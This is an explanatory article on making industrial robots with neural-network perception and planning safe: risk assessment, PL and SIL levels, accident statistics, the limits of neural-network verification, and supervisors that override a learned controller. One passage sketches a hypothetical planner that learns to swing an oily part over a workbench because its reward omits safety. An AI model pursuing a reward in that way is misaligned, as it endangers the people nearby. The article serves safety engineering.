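# Safety assurance for factory robots that pair learned components with auditable supervisors

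## How factory robots are kept safe

An industrial robot is a programmable arm that moves tools or parts along three or more axes without a person steering it. Car makers began using these arms in 1961, when General Motors installed one in a die-casting plant, and factories now use them for welding, painting, assembly, packing and loading other machines. A large arm can kill anyone in its path. Conventionally, the arm repeats a path that someone has checked beforehand, and a small amount of very dependable equipment stops it when a person comes too close. When neural networks find parts in camera images and work out the arm's motion, the arm no longer repeats a checked path. Manufacturers, factories and inspectors now have to settle whether the stopping equipment is enough for an engineer to show that a robot is safe when nobody can predict how its neural networks will behave.

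### The robot cell

A robot cell is a robot arm and everything around it. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the US workplace-safety agency's technical manual, lists the main components. The manipulator is the jointed arm. The controller is a computer that reads the sensors and drives the motors. A technician programs the arm from a teach pendant, a portable control box. The end-effector is the gripper, welding torch or other tool on the arm's wrist. The rest of the cell consists of conveyors, clamps, cameras and the machines that the robot serves.

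The safety equipment is separate from the robot's main controller. Switches on the fence gates, light curtains (rows of beams across an opening), laser scanners and emergency-stop buttons send signals to a safety controller, which runs a short program and can cut power to the motors whatever the main controller is commanding. Many robot cells are fenced, while others leave the floor open and rely on scanners or on an arm that moves too gently to injure anyone.

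ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts. The second, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the finished installation. It distinguishes the robot from the robot application, which also includes the tool, the workpieces, the task program and the surrounding machinery. Most of the danger comes from the application. In ISO's examples, a small hot bolt is a harmful load but a large box of paper tissues is not. OSHA warns that even an arm with a payload of 3 kilograms can do very dangerous work. The standard avoids the popular term "collaborative robot" for the same reason. In ISO's view, a firm can develop and validate an application as collaborative, but not an arm by itself.

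### Risk assessment

Before a cell goes into service, the integrator (the firm that builds the robot into the factory) carries out a risk assessment. The firm lists the ways the cell could hurt someone during production, setup, cleaning and repair. For each hazard, it estimates how bad the injury could be and how likely the injury is, given how often people come near and whether they could get out of the way.

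The team then reduces the risks in a fixed order. It starts with safer design, such as a lighter arm, rounded edges, or a wider gap where a hand could get caught. Next, it adds protective measures, including automatic safety functions, for the hazards that design cannot remove. Instructions, warning signs and training cover the rest. This order reflects how each measure can fail, since a rounded edge needs no power or attention, while a sensor can break and a tired worker can forget the manual. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists the same three categories for robot manufacturers.

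*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) examines three risk assessments, including one for a Korean line that assembles smartphone camera modules. Operators there load and unload parts less than two metres from the robot, with no barrier. The company found 27 hazards, 21 of them mechanical, and judged that 20 needed immediate action. The study's example of such action is personal protective equipment, which leaves the robot unchanged. None of the three assessments covered the operators' own habits or state of mind, although by the study's analysis such factors contributed to two-thirds of injuries. This omission matters because a hazard that the team doesn't list gets no safeguard, however reliable the equipment in the cell is.

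### Safety functions and their levels

A safety function is a function of the control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as stopping the robot when the gate opens. This function relies on the switch on the gate, the logic in the safety controller and the device that cuts power to the motors. Engineers grade these parts as a whole because one weak part is enough to defeat the function.

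Two standards rate safety functions on different scales. ISO 13849-1 assigns a performance level (PL) from a to e, and IEC 62061 assigns a safety integrity level (SIL), which for machinery runs from 1 to 3. According to ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, either can be used to evaluate a machine. Both scales are based on the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous when it leaves the safety function unable to act, for example when a relay contact welds shut and the motors keep their power. A broken wire that needlessly stops the robot does not count as a dangerous failure, though it interrupts production.

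| Dangerous failures per million hours | Performance level | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | PL a | none |
| 3 to 10 | PL b | SIL 1 |
| 1 to 3 | PL c | SIL 1 |
| 0.1 to 1 | PL d | SIL 2 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | PL e | SIL 3 |

PL d, the usual level for a robot's main safety functions, therefore means a probability of dangerous failure between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. A million hours is about 114 years of continuous running. A plant with a thousand such functions running continuously should expect roughly one to nine dangerous failures a year. Few would injure anyone, because a person would also have to be within reach of the hazard before a self-test or repair removed the fault.

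Designers reach the higher levels with long-lived components, built-in self-tests and duplicate circuits. In ISO 13849-1's category 3 arrangement, two channels check each other, and no single component fault can disable the function. Designers also have to guard against causes, such as overheating, that would disable both channels at once.

All these figures concern hardware that fails by chance. A programming mistake is present from the first day and gives the same wrong result whenever the same conditions return, so a second channel running the same code repeats it. Calculating component lifetimes will not reveal it. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer et al., 2019), the German accident insurers' guide to ISO 13849, therefore treats software and other systematic failures separately from the probability of failure. Software developers follow a prescribed process in which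 they specify what the safety function must do, derive the design of the system and its modules from that specification, and only then write code. They test the modules singly and together, validate the result, and keep records of every version. When they change something, they go back through the process. A label such as "PL d" thus combines a calculated number for the circuits with a claim about how carefully people wrote the program.

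### Stopping, keeping distance and limiting contact

The most familiar safety function is the protective stop, which automatically halts the robot to protect a person. For example, when someone steps through a light curtain, the robot brakes and stays still until the area is clear and the conditions for a restart are met. An emergency stop instead requires a person to notice the danger and press a button.

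Integrators use less restrictive methods on an open floor, because people couldn't share work with a robot that stopped whenever anyone came near. With speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how close a person is, and the robot slows as the gap shrinks and stops before contact. The gap has to be at least as long as the distance a person can walk while the sensor detects them, the controller reacts and the arm brakes. A formula in the standard gives the minimum distance based on these delays.

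Power and force limiting allows for contact between the robot and a person but keeps it too weak to injure. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* distinguishes transient contact, in which the arm pushes a body part that is free to move away, from quasi-static contact, in which it clamps a hand or another body part that cannot escape. ISO 10218 sets limits for both pressure and force. The pressure limits determine how hard sharp edges on tools and workpieces may press on a person, while the force limits usually determine this for broad or padded surfaces such as the arm itself.

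A robot arm that is otherwise gentle can be dangerous when it holds a sharp tool. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes experiments at the German Aerospace Center with a lightweight robot and tools including a screwdriver, a knife and a needle. In many of the tests, the researchers replaced the person with soft materials such as lamb tissue and artificial skin. With collision detection switched off, the tools penetrated deep into the tissue.

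### What ISO 10218:2025 requires

ISO published the current edition in February 2025, after nearly eight years of work according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 1 addresses the makers of robots and Part 2 the integrators. The previous edition, from 2011, had made PL d with a category 3 circuit the blanket requirement for safety-related control functions. Part 2 now goes through the safety functions one by one and gives each a default level. IBF Solutions lists four of them:

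| Safety function | Intended result | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | All hazardous machine functions cease | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | The hazardous functions under the control of the protective device cease | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function | A protective stop follows when the person inside the cell lets go of a hand-held switch | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | The robot stays below a set speed, at most 250 millimetres per second | PL d or SIL 2 |

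The emergency stop has the lowest level of the four because it only backs up the automatic safeguards. A designer may depart from a default level after a more thorough and more fully documented risk assessment. IBF Solutions describes the annex with these levels as informative, meaning advisory, but ISO's own table of contents marks the annex on safety function performance as normative, so designers would be wise to treat it as binding.

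The new edition also absorbed ISO/TS 15066, the separate specification for collaborative work, so the main standard now covers speed and separation monitoring and power and force limiting. Part 1 creates a class of robots too weak to pose a significant hazard, for which PL b is usually enough. Part 2 adds a "normal stop", a safe way to halt the machine at the end of a shift without dropping its load, partly to discourage workers from using the emergency button for this. Both parts gained cybersecurity requirements. ISO's list of the main changes to Part 2 does not include machine learning. Both parts have been harmonised standards in the European Union since 7 September 2026, which gives them legal weight there.

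### When robots injure people

Most of the serious accidents on record happened while normal production was interrupted. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths. In 32 of them, the robot was moving under its own power when it made contact with the victim. Maintenance appears in the records of 24 cases, and 12 of the 17 with details involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. In a case federal investigators examined in 1984, a robot arm struck and killed a worker who had entered a die-casting cell without shutting off and locking out the power.

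Korean records show a similar pattern. Of the 369 accidents that Lee and colleagues collected for 2009 to 2019, 43 per cent happened during maintenance and 11 per cent during installation or preparation. The other 46 per cent happened while the robot was operating, but during abnormal tasks, such as removing debris without stopping the robot properly. Just over half of all accidents involved trapping or crushing.

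*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders and colleagues, 2024) covers 77 severe accidents in the United States between 2015 and 2022. The 54 that involved stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, and Sanders and colleagues call for safeguards that can detect a single hand or foot. Milder injuries are far more common. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,076 claims, 85 per cent of which involved no more than a week away from work. Claims fell by 51 per cent over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better standards may have helped, but they did not measure claims per robot or per hour worked, so the study cannot establish the cause.

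These records provide little basis for judging the risks of learned software, since most of the fatal cases, at least, seem to involve traditional industrial robots. They do show that safeguards must also work when production is interrupted, because much of the danger arises then. A safety system that often halts the robot unnecessarily may even add to the danger, because every interruption gives someone a reason to enter the robot's work area.

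### What learning changes

In a conventional cell, a technician teaches the robot its path in manual mode, using the pendant to move the arm to each point and store that position. The technician then runs the finished program slowly and watches, and colleagues can review the program before production starts. OSHA notes that the resulting motion is predictable as long as the parts and surroundings stay the same, but warns that complex programs contain rare movements that can surprise people. A reviewer with enough patience can still find every movement in the program.

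A learned component is software that engineers fit to data rather than write as rules. A typical example is a robot that picks mixed parts from a bin. One neural network uses a camera image to select a part and a grip, and a second computes the motion to reach the part. Each motion is different, and nobody has seen that exact motion before the arm makes it. Reviewers can inspect the network's numerical weights, but they can't work out from them what the arm will do when a part lies at an odd angle or the factory installs new lamps. A component is a black box if nobody can work out how it will behave in new situations by inspecting it.

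The usual remedy is a supervisor, a separate module that checks the robot's state or the learned component's output and can change, reject or override that output. The idea is not entirely new, since the scanner and safety controller in an ordinary robot cell already stop the arm regardless of the program that moves it.

How much a network's errors matter for safety depends on its job. In one design, a laser scanner and a safety controller stop the bin-picking arm whenever someone enters, and the whole chain meets PL d. The network only chooses grips, which is outside the safety function. If it chooses a bad grip, the gripper drops a part, but the protective stop is as reliable as before. In a second design, the integrator replaces the scanner with a camera and a network trained to recognise people, so this network performs a safety function. If it misses a worker crouching behind a crate,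 the arm does not stop, and the function has failed dangerously even though the hardware is working correctly. The hardware failure rate does not include such errors. The prescribed software process does not deal with them easily either, because it begins with a specification, and nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels are a person.

Leaving the network outside the safety function makes the safety argument much easier, but the integrator still has to show that the safety functions give enough protection for any motion the network can command, including motions that never occurred in testing. In an open cell with power and force limiting, the integrator measures contact pressure for particular tools, parts and arm positions. Those measurements do not cover a sharp part that the network picks up by the wrong end. In a fenced cell, a fast arm can throw a part over the fence even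 if the gate switch is perfectly reliable.

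## Why learned perception and planning are hard to verify

Robot makers and integrators use several kinds of learned component, and one cell may contain more than one. The components differ in their inputs, in how directly their outputs move the arm, and in where their training data comes from.

| Component | Input | Output | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection and pose estimation | Camera or depth image | Type, position and orientation of each part | Images with labels from people or a simulator |
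| Visual servoing | Live camera images during the motion | Small corrections to the arm's movement | Images paired with the right correction |
| Imitation learning | Camera images and joint positions | Next movements of arm and gripper | Recordings of a person doing the task |
| Reinforcement-learned motion planning | Joint positions, target and obstacles | A path or a stream of joint commands | Trial and error with a numerical reward |
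| Vision-language-action model | Camera images and an instruction in words | Motor commands | Large collections of images, text and robot recordings, often followed by demonstrations of the task |

### What the components do

A detector finds and labels the parts in an image, and a pose estimator estimates each part's position and orientation. Ordinary software can then plan a motion to that pose. Because a pose is a few numbers with a physical meaning, a simple program can reject one that lies outside the bin, but it can't detect when a pose inside the bin is wrong by 20 degrees.

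In visual servoing, the controller compares the current camera image with the one expected at the goal and moves the arm slightly to reduce the difference, repeating this many times a second. Traditional versions calculate the correction from geometry, while learned versions use a neural network for some or all of the calculation. Each correction changes the next image, so a small error can grow in ways that a test on stored images would miss. *Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks* (Adigun, Camilli and colleagues, 2021) cites studies in which such offline tests uncovered safety violations less effectively than tests of the running system.

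In imitation learning, a person demonstrates a task, perhaps by guiding the robot's arm by hand, and engineers train a network to produce similar movements in similar situations. The learned movement may still differ from the demonstration. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) describes an experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum. The robot's hand moved quite differently from the demonstrator's because the two hands had different structures and gripped differently. A factory that has assessed the demonstrated movement may therefore have to assess the learned one separately.

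Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstration with a score called the reward. The software tries movements, receives more reward for reaching the target and less for hitting something, and adjusts its weights to raise the total. While learning, the software makes bad movements as well as good ones, which Eder and colleagues consider intolerable beside a person. Engineers can do much of the training in simulation, but a simulator never reproduces friction, flexible parts and camera images exactly, so the real arm may behave differently.

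A vision-language-action model uses one network to turn camera images and an operator's typed instruction, such as "put the brackets in the blue tray", into motor commands. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) classes these models as robotic foundation models, which engineers can adapt to many tasks and robots with little extra work. OpenVLA, an openly available example, needs 10 to 150 demonstrations for a new task. Some designs pair a slow reasoning part with a fast acting part. Developers often show such models only in laboratories, on table-tops or in kitchens, so there is little experience with them in factories.

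### Four obstacles to verification

Traditional safety engineering depends on conditions that learned components rarely meet. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) lists a human operator who can take over, deterministic behaviour that makes a system testable, a well-defined operating context, and a complete and correct specification before operation begins. A network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same image, but a factory camera hardly ever delivers exactly the same image twice, and the paper cites attacks that fool a deep network by changing a single pixel.

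The most basic obstacle is the lack of a specification. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that requirements such as "the program must finish" come naturally for ordinary programs, but that it may be unclear what correctness means for a neural network. If a camera has to detect people near a robot, an engineer must decide whether that includes a forearm reaching round a pallet, a welder behind a mask and apron, or a reflection in a steel door. In practice, labelled images stand in for the specification, so any distinction missing from the labels is missing from the specification too. SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023), drawn up by a group of German companies and researchers, gives an example from road traffic. If a database labels pedestrians without separating children from adults,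 a driver-assistance system may wrongly treat a child chasing a ball as someone who will check for traffic.

Reward functions can also omit safety requirements. Bharadhwaj (2021), in *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, imagines a robot that is rewarded for placing a cup of water in the right spot. The reward does not penalize spilling the water over electronics on the way. Similarly, a factory robot's planner rewarded for short cycle times could learn to swing an oily part over somebody's workbench.

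Unfamiliar inputs also make verification hard, because a network that performs well on its training data may fail when conditions change. Adigun and colleagues simulated an arm and an operator at a conveyor belt, with a network that detected the moving objects and the operator's hands. A search program varied the conditions to find moments when the operator came too close to the arm. One violation occurred after the belt speed rose from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second, a change that a production manager might make without considering the camera. Lighting, background colour and the contrast between the background and the operator can also affect detection.

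Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a small network that classified 96 per cent of German road signs correctly. Its accuracy dropped to 88 per cent on Belgian signs and 82 per cent on Chinese ones, although the developers had removed all sign types that were not in the German set.

Learned components also tend to make errors in clusters. Suppose a network misses a person in one camera image out of 100. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the person in ten given images in a row would be one in 10^20. But a worker in grey overalls who kneels in front of a grey machine looks much the same in every image, so the network may miss her for as long as she kneels there. The same 1 per cent error rate could then mean that the network misses her for 36 consecutive seconds in an hour.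 A second camera helps less if it feeds the same network, just as a second safety channel running the same code repeats a programming mistake. Rueß and Burton mention a fatal car crash that involved a white truck, a bright sky and an unlucky combination of the truck's height and angle. Each of these conditions is ordinary by itself, and a test programme that varies one condition at a time would not combine them.

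A network's confidence score is a poor warning of such errors. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are correct, so that nine in ten answers with a score of 0.9 are right. Suppose a sorting network is trained to recognise three kinds of part (bolts, brackets and flanges), and a common final step scales their scores to add up to 1. If a glove falls onto the belt, the network still has to divide the whole score among the three parts, and it may label the glove a bracket with a score of 0.97. A rule that slows the robot when the score drops below 0.8 would not slow it here. According to the SafeTRANS roadmap, networks are overconfident even on familiar inputs and especially on unrelated ones, and calibrating them for both at once was an unsolved problem. Researchers have since worked on calibration for vision-language-action models too, as Kube and colleagues note, but a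 score that is well calibrated in the laboratory can still mislead when the factory changes.

### How much testing would be enough

Verifying a learned component by running the robot and counting failures can take centuries. Suppose an integrator wants to show that a network for detecting people fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, the upper limit for PL d. If these failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below λ, the integrator needs a failure-free test long enough to bring this probability down to 5 per cent, which gives λT = ln 20, or about 3. For a rate of one in a million per hour, T is about 3 million hours, or some 340 years of continuous running.

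That figure assumes the network never fails during the test. If it fails once, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. For the upper limit of PL e, the failure-free test would take 30 million hours. A more realistic trial, in which one cell runs for a full year without failing, only supports a claim of fewer than about 340 dangerous failures per million hours, while even PL a, the lowest level, allows no more than 100.

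Running many robots at once shortens the calendar time. A thousand identical cells would accumulate 3 million hours in about four months. However, this calculation assumes that the cells provide independent evidence, and cells with the same network, lamps and parts largely repeat the same test. It also assumes that the software does not change. Retraining the network or adjusting a threshold produces a different component, so strictly speaking the count of hours restarts from zero.

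The test conditions must also be representative. Hours when nobody comes near the robot do not test whether the network detects people. If people normally approach ten times an hour, one failure in a million hours corresponds to one in ten million approaches, and the integrator would need 30 million failure-free approaches with a realistic mix of clothing, postures and lighting. Someone also has to notice every failure, and a missed detection that injures nobody may leave no trace. A search program like the one Adigun and colleagues used can find dangerous conditions with far fewer trials, but it cannot supply the failure rate, because it deliberately seeks out bad conditions and provides little information about how often they arise in the factory.

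Defenders of learned components can fairly reply that nobody certifies ordinary safety software by counting test hours either. Inspectors rely on the prescribed development process. Even hardware failure rates usually come from calculations with component data, not from running a safety controller for 340 years. The testing argument therefore rules out only claims that rest on testing alone, and it does so for any kind of software.

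The prescribed process gives much weaker assurance for learned components, because they have no complete specification and no readable code to review. Rueß and Burton conclude that established software safety standards in aviation and the car industry do not readily apply to such systems. A mathematical proof about the finished network would avoid both the counting and the code review.

### What formal verification can prove

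Formal verification aims to cover every input in a region, rather than the single input that a test checks. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) defines the problem as showing that, for a network f and a set of inputs X, the output f(x) has a required property for every x in X. In practice, the tool searches for a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves the property. The most widely studied property is local robustness, which holds for a correctly labeled image if the network's label stays the same whenever each pixel value changes by at most a small amount ε.

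Many tools begin by calculating upper and lower bounds for each value in the network, layer by layer. These bounds never exclude a possible value, but they can be loose. Suppose two values are always equal and both lie between 0 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but a tool that tracks the two ranges separately can only bound it between −1 and 1. If the final bounds are too loose to show whether the required property holds, the tool splits the problem into cases, such as one where a particular neuron is active and one where it is inactive, and calculates tighter bounds for each. Each additional neuron it splits can double the number of cases, so the tool can run out of time on large networks.

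Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets, which contained 3,618 problems in total. They include the following:

| Network's job | Parameters | What the tool has to prove |
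|---|---|---|
| Certifying the safety of simple control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety conditions hold in every state within set bounds |
| Advising aircraft on how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | The advice has certain properties over ranges of five inputs |
| Classifying small photographs with a vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
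| Recognising objects indoors from a moving camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The label stays the same when the camera moves by, for example, 0.01 millimetres |
| Classifying large photographs | 138 million | The label survives changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

The presence of a network with 138 million parameters in the competition does not show that engineers can routinely verify networks of that size, because a network can be included without any tool solving its problems. Vision-language-action models often have billions of parameters. The competition's transformers, which belong to the same broad family of networks, have only two or three layers because the researchers who supplied them shrank them to make verification feasible. These transformers classify only about 60 per cent of unaltered images correctly. The competition's object detector is a simplified version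 of YOLO, a popular family of detectors, and works on images of 52 by 52 pixels.

The control problems come closest to a safety claim for a whole machine. For these, the tool has to prove that every state the certificate accepts as safe satisfies the constraints, and that the system never leaves this set of states once it is inside. Such a proof covers all states within the bounds rather than only those near a few examples. However, these systems have two to six state variables, while a six-axis arm has twelve, counting the position and speed of each joint. The proof also depends on an accurate model of how the machine moves.

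Ladner and colleagues report results for α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, on image networks specially trained to make proofs easier. One network labelled 83.5 per cent of small test photographs correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the photographs, the verifier could prove that changing each pixel value by up to 2/255, less than 1 per cent of the brightness range, would not alter the correct label. When the limit was raised to 8/255, a network trained for that limit labelled 57.2 per cent correctly, and the proofs covered 35.5 per cent. A wider network was slightly more accurate than the first at the 2/255 limit, but the verifier left 14 per cent of its problems undecided after 1,000 seconds each. Few factories would accept a parts detector that mislabels about four images in ten, even with proofs for about a third of all images.

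### Why a proof about pixels is not a proof about people

Even a perfect score on these tests would leave out most of what an integrator needs to know. Local robustness covers only small changes to particular, correctly labelled images. When a worker walks into the cell, the camera records new images that may differ greatly from all of them. Running the verifier on every new image would not solve this, because a proof that takes minutes is too slow for a robot that must stop in a fraction of a second, and because nobody has labelled the new image. If the network has missed the worker, the verifier may just prove that the network would also miss her in every slightly altered version of the image.

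The proofs also cover the wrong kinds of image change. A person raising an arm changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, while a faint change across all pixels may be irrelevant to safety. SafeTRANS criticises the usual limits on pixel changes because they are not based on the needs of particular applications and largely fail to account for some misclassifications being far more dangerous than others.

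Some researchers therefore describe the changes in physical terms. The indoor-camera problems in the competition cover every image that a small movement of the camera along one axis could produce. If each proof allows 0.01 millimetres of movement in either direction, an engineer would need 500 proofs to cover one centimetre and 125 million to cover a one-centimetre cube. Vibration from a nearby press could easily move a camera by more than one proof allows. Other problems use a second network that generates camera images from a few inputs, such as the distance to an obstacle. The tool can then prove a statement about all distances within a range, which is closer to what a safety engineer wants. But the proof applies only to the generated images, so someone still has to show that they include everything the real camera could record.

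A proof about a network also may not hold for the program that runs on the robot. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can change with the details of the calculation. The tools also read networks in a standard file format called ONNX, which according to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) lacks a formal semantics, a mathematically exact definition of what a network in this format computes. Checking the program code itself would solve part of the problem, but in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), tools that do this solved fewer than 10% of the problems that contained whole networks.

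The verifiers can have bugs too. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and it includes some problems with known answers so that the organisers can catch false proofs. A team at Stony Brook University built the second-place tool, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. A factory inspector who relies on a proof would need some evidence that the software that produced it is sound.

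### How robotic foundation models measure up

The most flexible learned components also have the least published evidence of safety. In March 2026, Kube and colleagues at Siemens and the University of Wuppertal assessed 324 robotic foundation models against 149 criteria for industrial use. The criteria cover the model and its surroundings, including logging, documentation and safety equipment. The best model, Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 18, or about 12 per cent. It scored well on adaptability but met no criteria for precision, real-time performance or integration.

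Only 11 of the 324 models (3.4 per cent) met at least one criterion for safety and compliance, while 76 per cent met at least one for adaptability. Researchers are aware of the subject, since 81 per cent of the papers contained something relevant to the criterion on reacting to danger in real time, but only one model met that criterion.

These figures need some caution because a language model did the grading. For each of the 48,276 combinations of model and criterion, GPT-5.1 checked the paper for clear evidence. Kube and colleagues told it to answer no when in doubt, and they treat the scores as a lower bound. A developer may have built a safeguard without describing it. The literature search ended in October 2025, so newer models are missing.

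The researchers checked the grading against expert judgement for only three papers. GPT-5.1's decisions matched the experts' in 96.6 per cent of 447 cases, but a grader that marked every criterion unfulfilled would have scored 93 per cent, because the experts found only 31 fulfilled. GPT-5.1 missed 7 of those 31 and wrongly accepted 8 others, so its total was one higher than the experts'. In this small sample, the grading did not understate the models' overall maturity, though it may have missed work that developers left out of their papers.

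Errors of this size could easily change the 3.4 per cent figure, which rests on a few positive decisions, but they would not turn a score of 12 per cent into a high one. A robot that uses a low-scoring model is not necessarily dangerous, since an integrator can add some of the missing safeguards around the model. Kube and colleagues recommend building robots in layers, where separate components generate movements, check them and provide the safety controls, so that engineers can test each component independently.

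## Supervisors that override a learned controller

Even if nobody can prove that a neural network will give only safe commands, an integrator can still try to show that its unsafe commands never hurt anyone. To do this, engineers place a supervisor between the network and the motors and add a simple backup controller that takes the robot to a safe state when the supervisor intervenes. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, recommend looking for such designs first, because making the network itself trustworthy usually means restricting what it can do.

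### The argument in four premises

The safety argument for a supervised robot has four premises:

1. Every command from the learned component passes through the supervisor before it reaches the motors.
2. The supervisor recognises each hazardous state in time.
3. From any state in which the supervisor intervenes, the backup controller can reach a safe state.
4. The supervisor and the backup controller are dependable and independent of the learned component.

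If all four are true, people are safe from the robot whatever the network does, so engineers can retrain the network without restarting a count of test hours. Winther and Fredriksen make the same point about networks that keep learning during operation.

Each premise can fail in ordinary ways. An integrator might send every arm movement through the supervisor but connect the gripper directly to the network's computer, so the network can still drop a part on someone's foot. A supervisor that monitors only the arm's position and speed cannot detect that the gripper is holding something sharp, and one that relies on sensors to find people will miss anyone the sensors miss. A backup controller may need more room to brake than the robot has left. If the supervisor runs on the same computer as the network, one crash can disable both.

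Winther and Fredriksen use the older term "safety bag" for an architecture that keeps an AI failure from putting the system into a hazardous state, and they compare two versions. In the first, the machine already has an independent safety function, like the scanner and safety controller in an ordinary robot cell. The supervisor only has to keep the network from triggering that function too often, so a mistake by the supervisor leads to lost production time. In the second, the machine has no separate safety function, so the supervisor and the old control program must keep it safe by themselves. Engineers then have to show that the supervisor hands control to the old program before the machine becomes unsafe, that the old program can then avoid an unsafe state, and that neither the AI nor the supervisor can make the old program fail.

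Winther and Fredriksen prefer the version with an independent safety function. They consider the other version workable in many situations, depending on how fast the process can change. A chemical tank may take minutes to overheat, but a robot arm can reach a person in a fraction of a second, so the integrator has to calculate exactly when the supervisor must act.

### Switching to a backup controller

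The classic design is the Simplex architecture, named for the simple controller that backs up a complex one. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) write in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* that Lui Sha and his colleagues proposed it in 1994 so that engineers could safely try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. Engineers have since applied it to aircraft, drones and ground robots, often under the broader name "runtime assurance".

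A Simplex system has a backup controller, a decision module and a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe. At each check, the decision module reads the robot's state and calculates whether the robot could get into a position from which the backup controller could not rescue it. If so, the decision module connects the motors to the backup controller, which moves the robot away from danger. The high-performance controller can take over again when the robot is well clear. Otherwise, the high-performance controller stays in control.

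Suppose an arm on a single-axis rail is moving at v = 1 m/s towards a limit that it must not pass. It can brake at a = 5 m/s², so it needs v²/(2a) = 0.1 metres to stop. The decision module checks the arm only every 10 milliseconds, so the supervisor can't wait until exactly 0.1 metres remain. The arm may be slightly further away at one check and too close to stop at the next.

In the worst case, the network accelerates at 5 m/s² for the whole 10 milliseconds between two checks. The axis travels 1 × 0.01 + ½ × 5 × 0.01² = 0.01025 metres in this time and reaches 1.05 m/s. It needs another 1.05²/10 = 0.11025 metres to stop. The total is 0.1205 metres, so the supervisor must switch at about 0.12 metres.

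For a check interval Δ, the switching distance is v²/(2a) + 2vΔ + aΔ², as long as the network cannot accelerate the axis harder than the brakes can slow it. With a check every 100 milliseconds, the distance would grow to 0.35 metres. A communication delay between the supervisor and the robot increases it in the same way.

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, proved a general guarantee for this kind of switching. SOTER is a programming framework for robots, which they tried out on a surveillance drone. The engineer defines a safe region and a smaller, safer region inside it. For the axis, the safe region contains every combination of distance and speed from which it can still brake in time. The proof needs three main conditions:

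- The decision module and both controllers run at least once in every period Δ.
- If the backup controller starts anywhere in the safe region, it keeps the robot in that region for good.
- From anywhere in the safer region, no sequence of commands can take the robot out of the safe region within 2Δ.

The decision module switches to the backup controller as soon as any sequence of commands could take the robot out of the safe region within 2Δ. It returns control to the learned controller only when the robot is in the safer region.

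The proof goes from one check to the next. If the high-performance controller has control after a check, no command can take the robot out of the safe region within the next 2Δ. At the next check, Δ later, the robot is still safe and will stay safe for at least another Δ. If the decision module switches at that check, the backup controller runs at least once within that Δ and keeps the robot safe from then on. If the decision module does not switch, the same reasoning applies to the following period. The robot therefore never leaves the safe region. Looking 2Δ ahead allows one period for the next check and one for the backup controller to run, which moves the switching point for the axis from 0.12 to 0.142 metres.

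The only information the theorem requires about the network is which commands it can issue. If the motor in the example could accelerate at 8 m/s² instead of 5, the calculation would no longer be valid. Desai and colleagues also assume that the robot's estimate of its own position and speed is correct within known bounds. For the drone, they further assume stationary obstacles at known positions and no wind. These assumptions fit a fixed limit on a rail well, but not a person walking past.

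### Correcting the command

A switching supervisor lets the network control the robot until the last moment and then takes over completely, so each intervention may end in hard braking. Other supervisors intervene earlier and change the command only as much as necessary.

One method uses a control barrier function, a formula h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For the axis, h = d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the limit, v is the speed and a is the deceleration under full braking. This h is the distance that would remain after full braking. The supervisor accepts only commands that satisfy dh/dt ≥ −γh, where γ is a constant that the engineer chooses. The margin h can therefore shrink no faster than e^(−γt), which approaches zero but never reaches it, because the maximum rate of shrinkage is proportional to the margin left.

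Suppose the axis is 0.2 metres from the limit, still moving at 1 m/s, and γ is 5 per second. The margin h is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 metres. If u is the acceleration towards the limit, the distance shrinks at the rate v while the braking distance grows at the rate vu/a, so dh/dt = −v − vu/a = −1 − u/5. The condition is −1 − u/5 ≥ −0.5, which means u ≤ −2.5. The supervisor therefore requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s², half the axis's maximum, although the switch would not act until the axis had moved another 8 centimetres.

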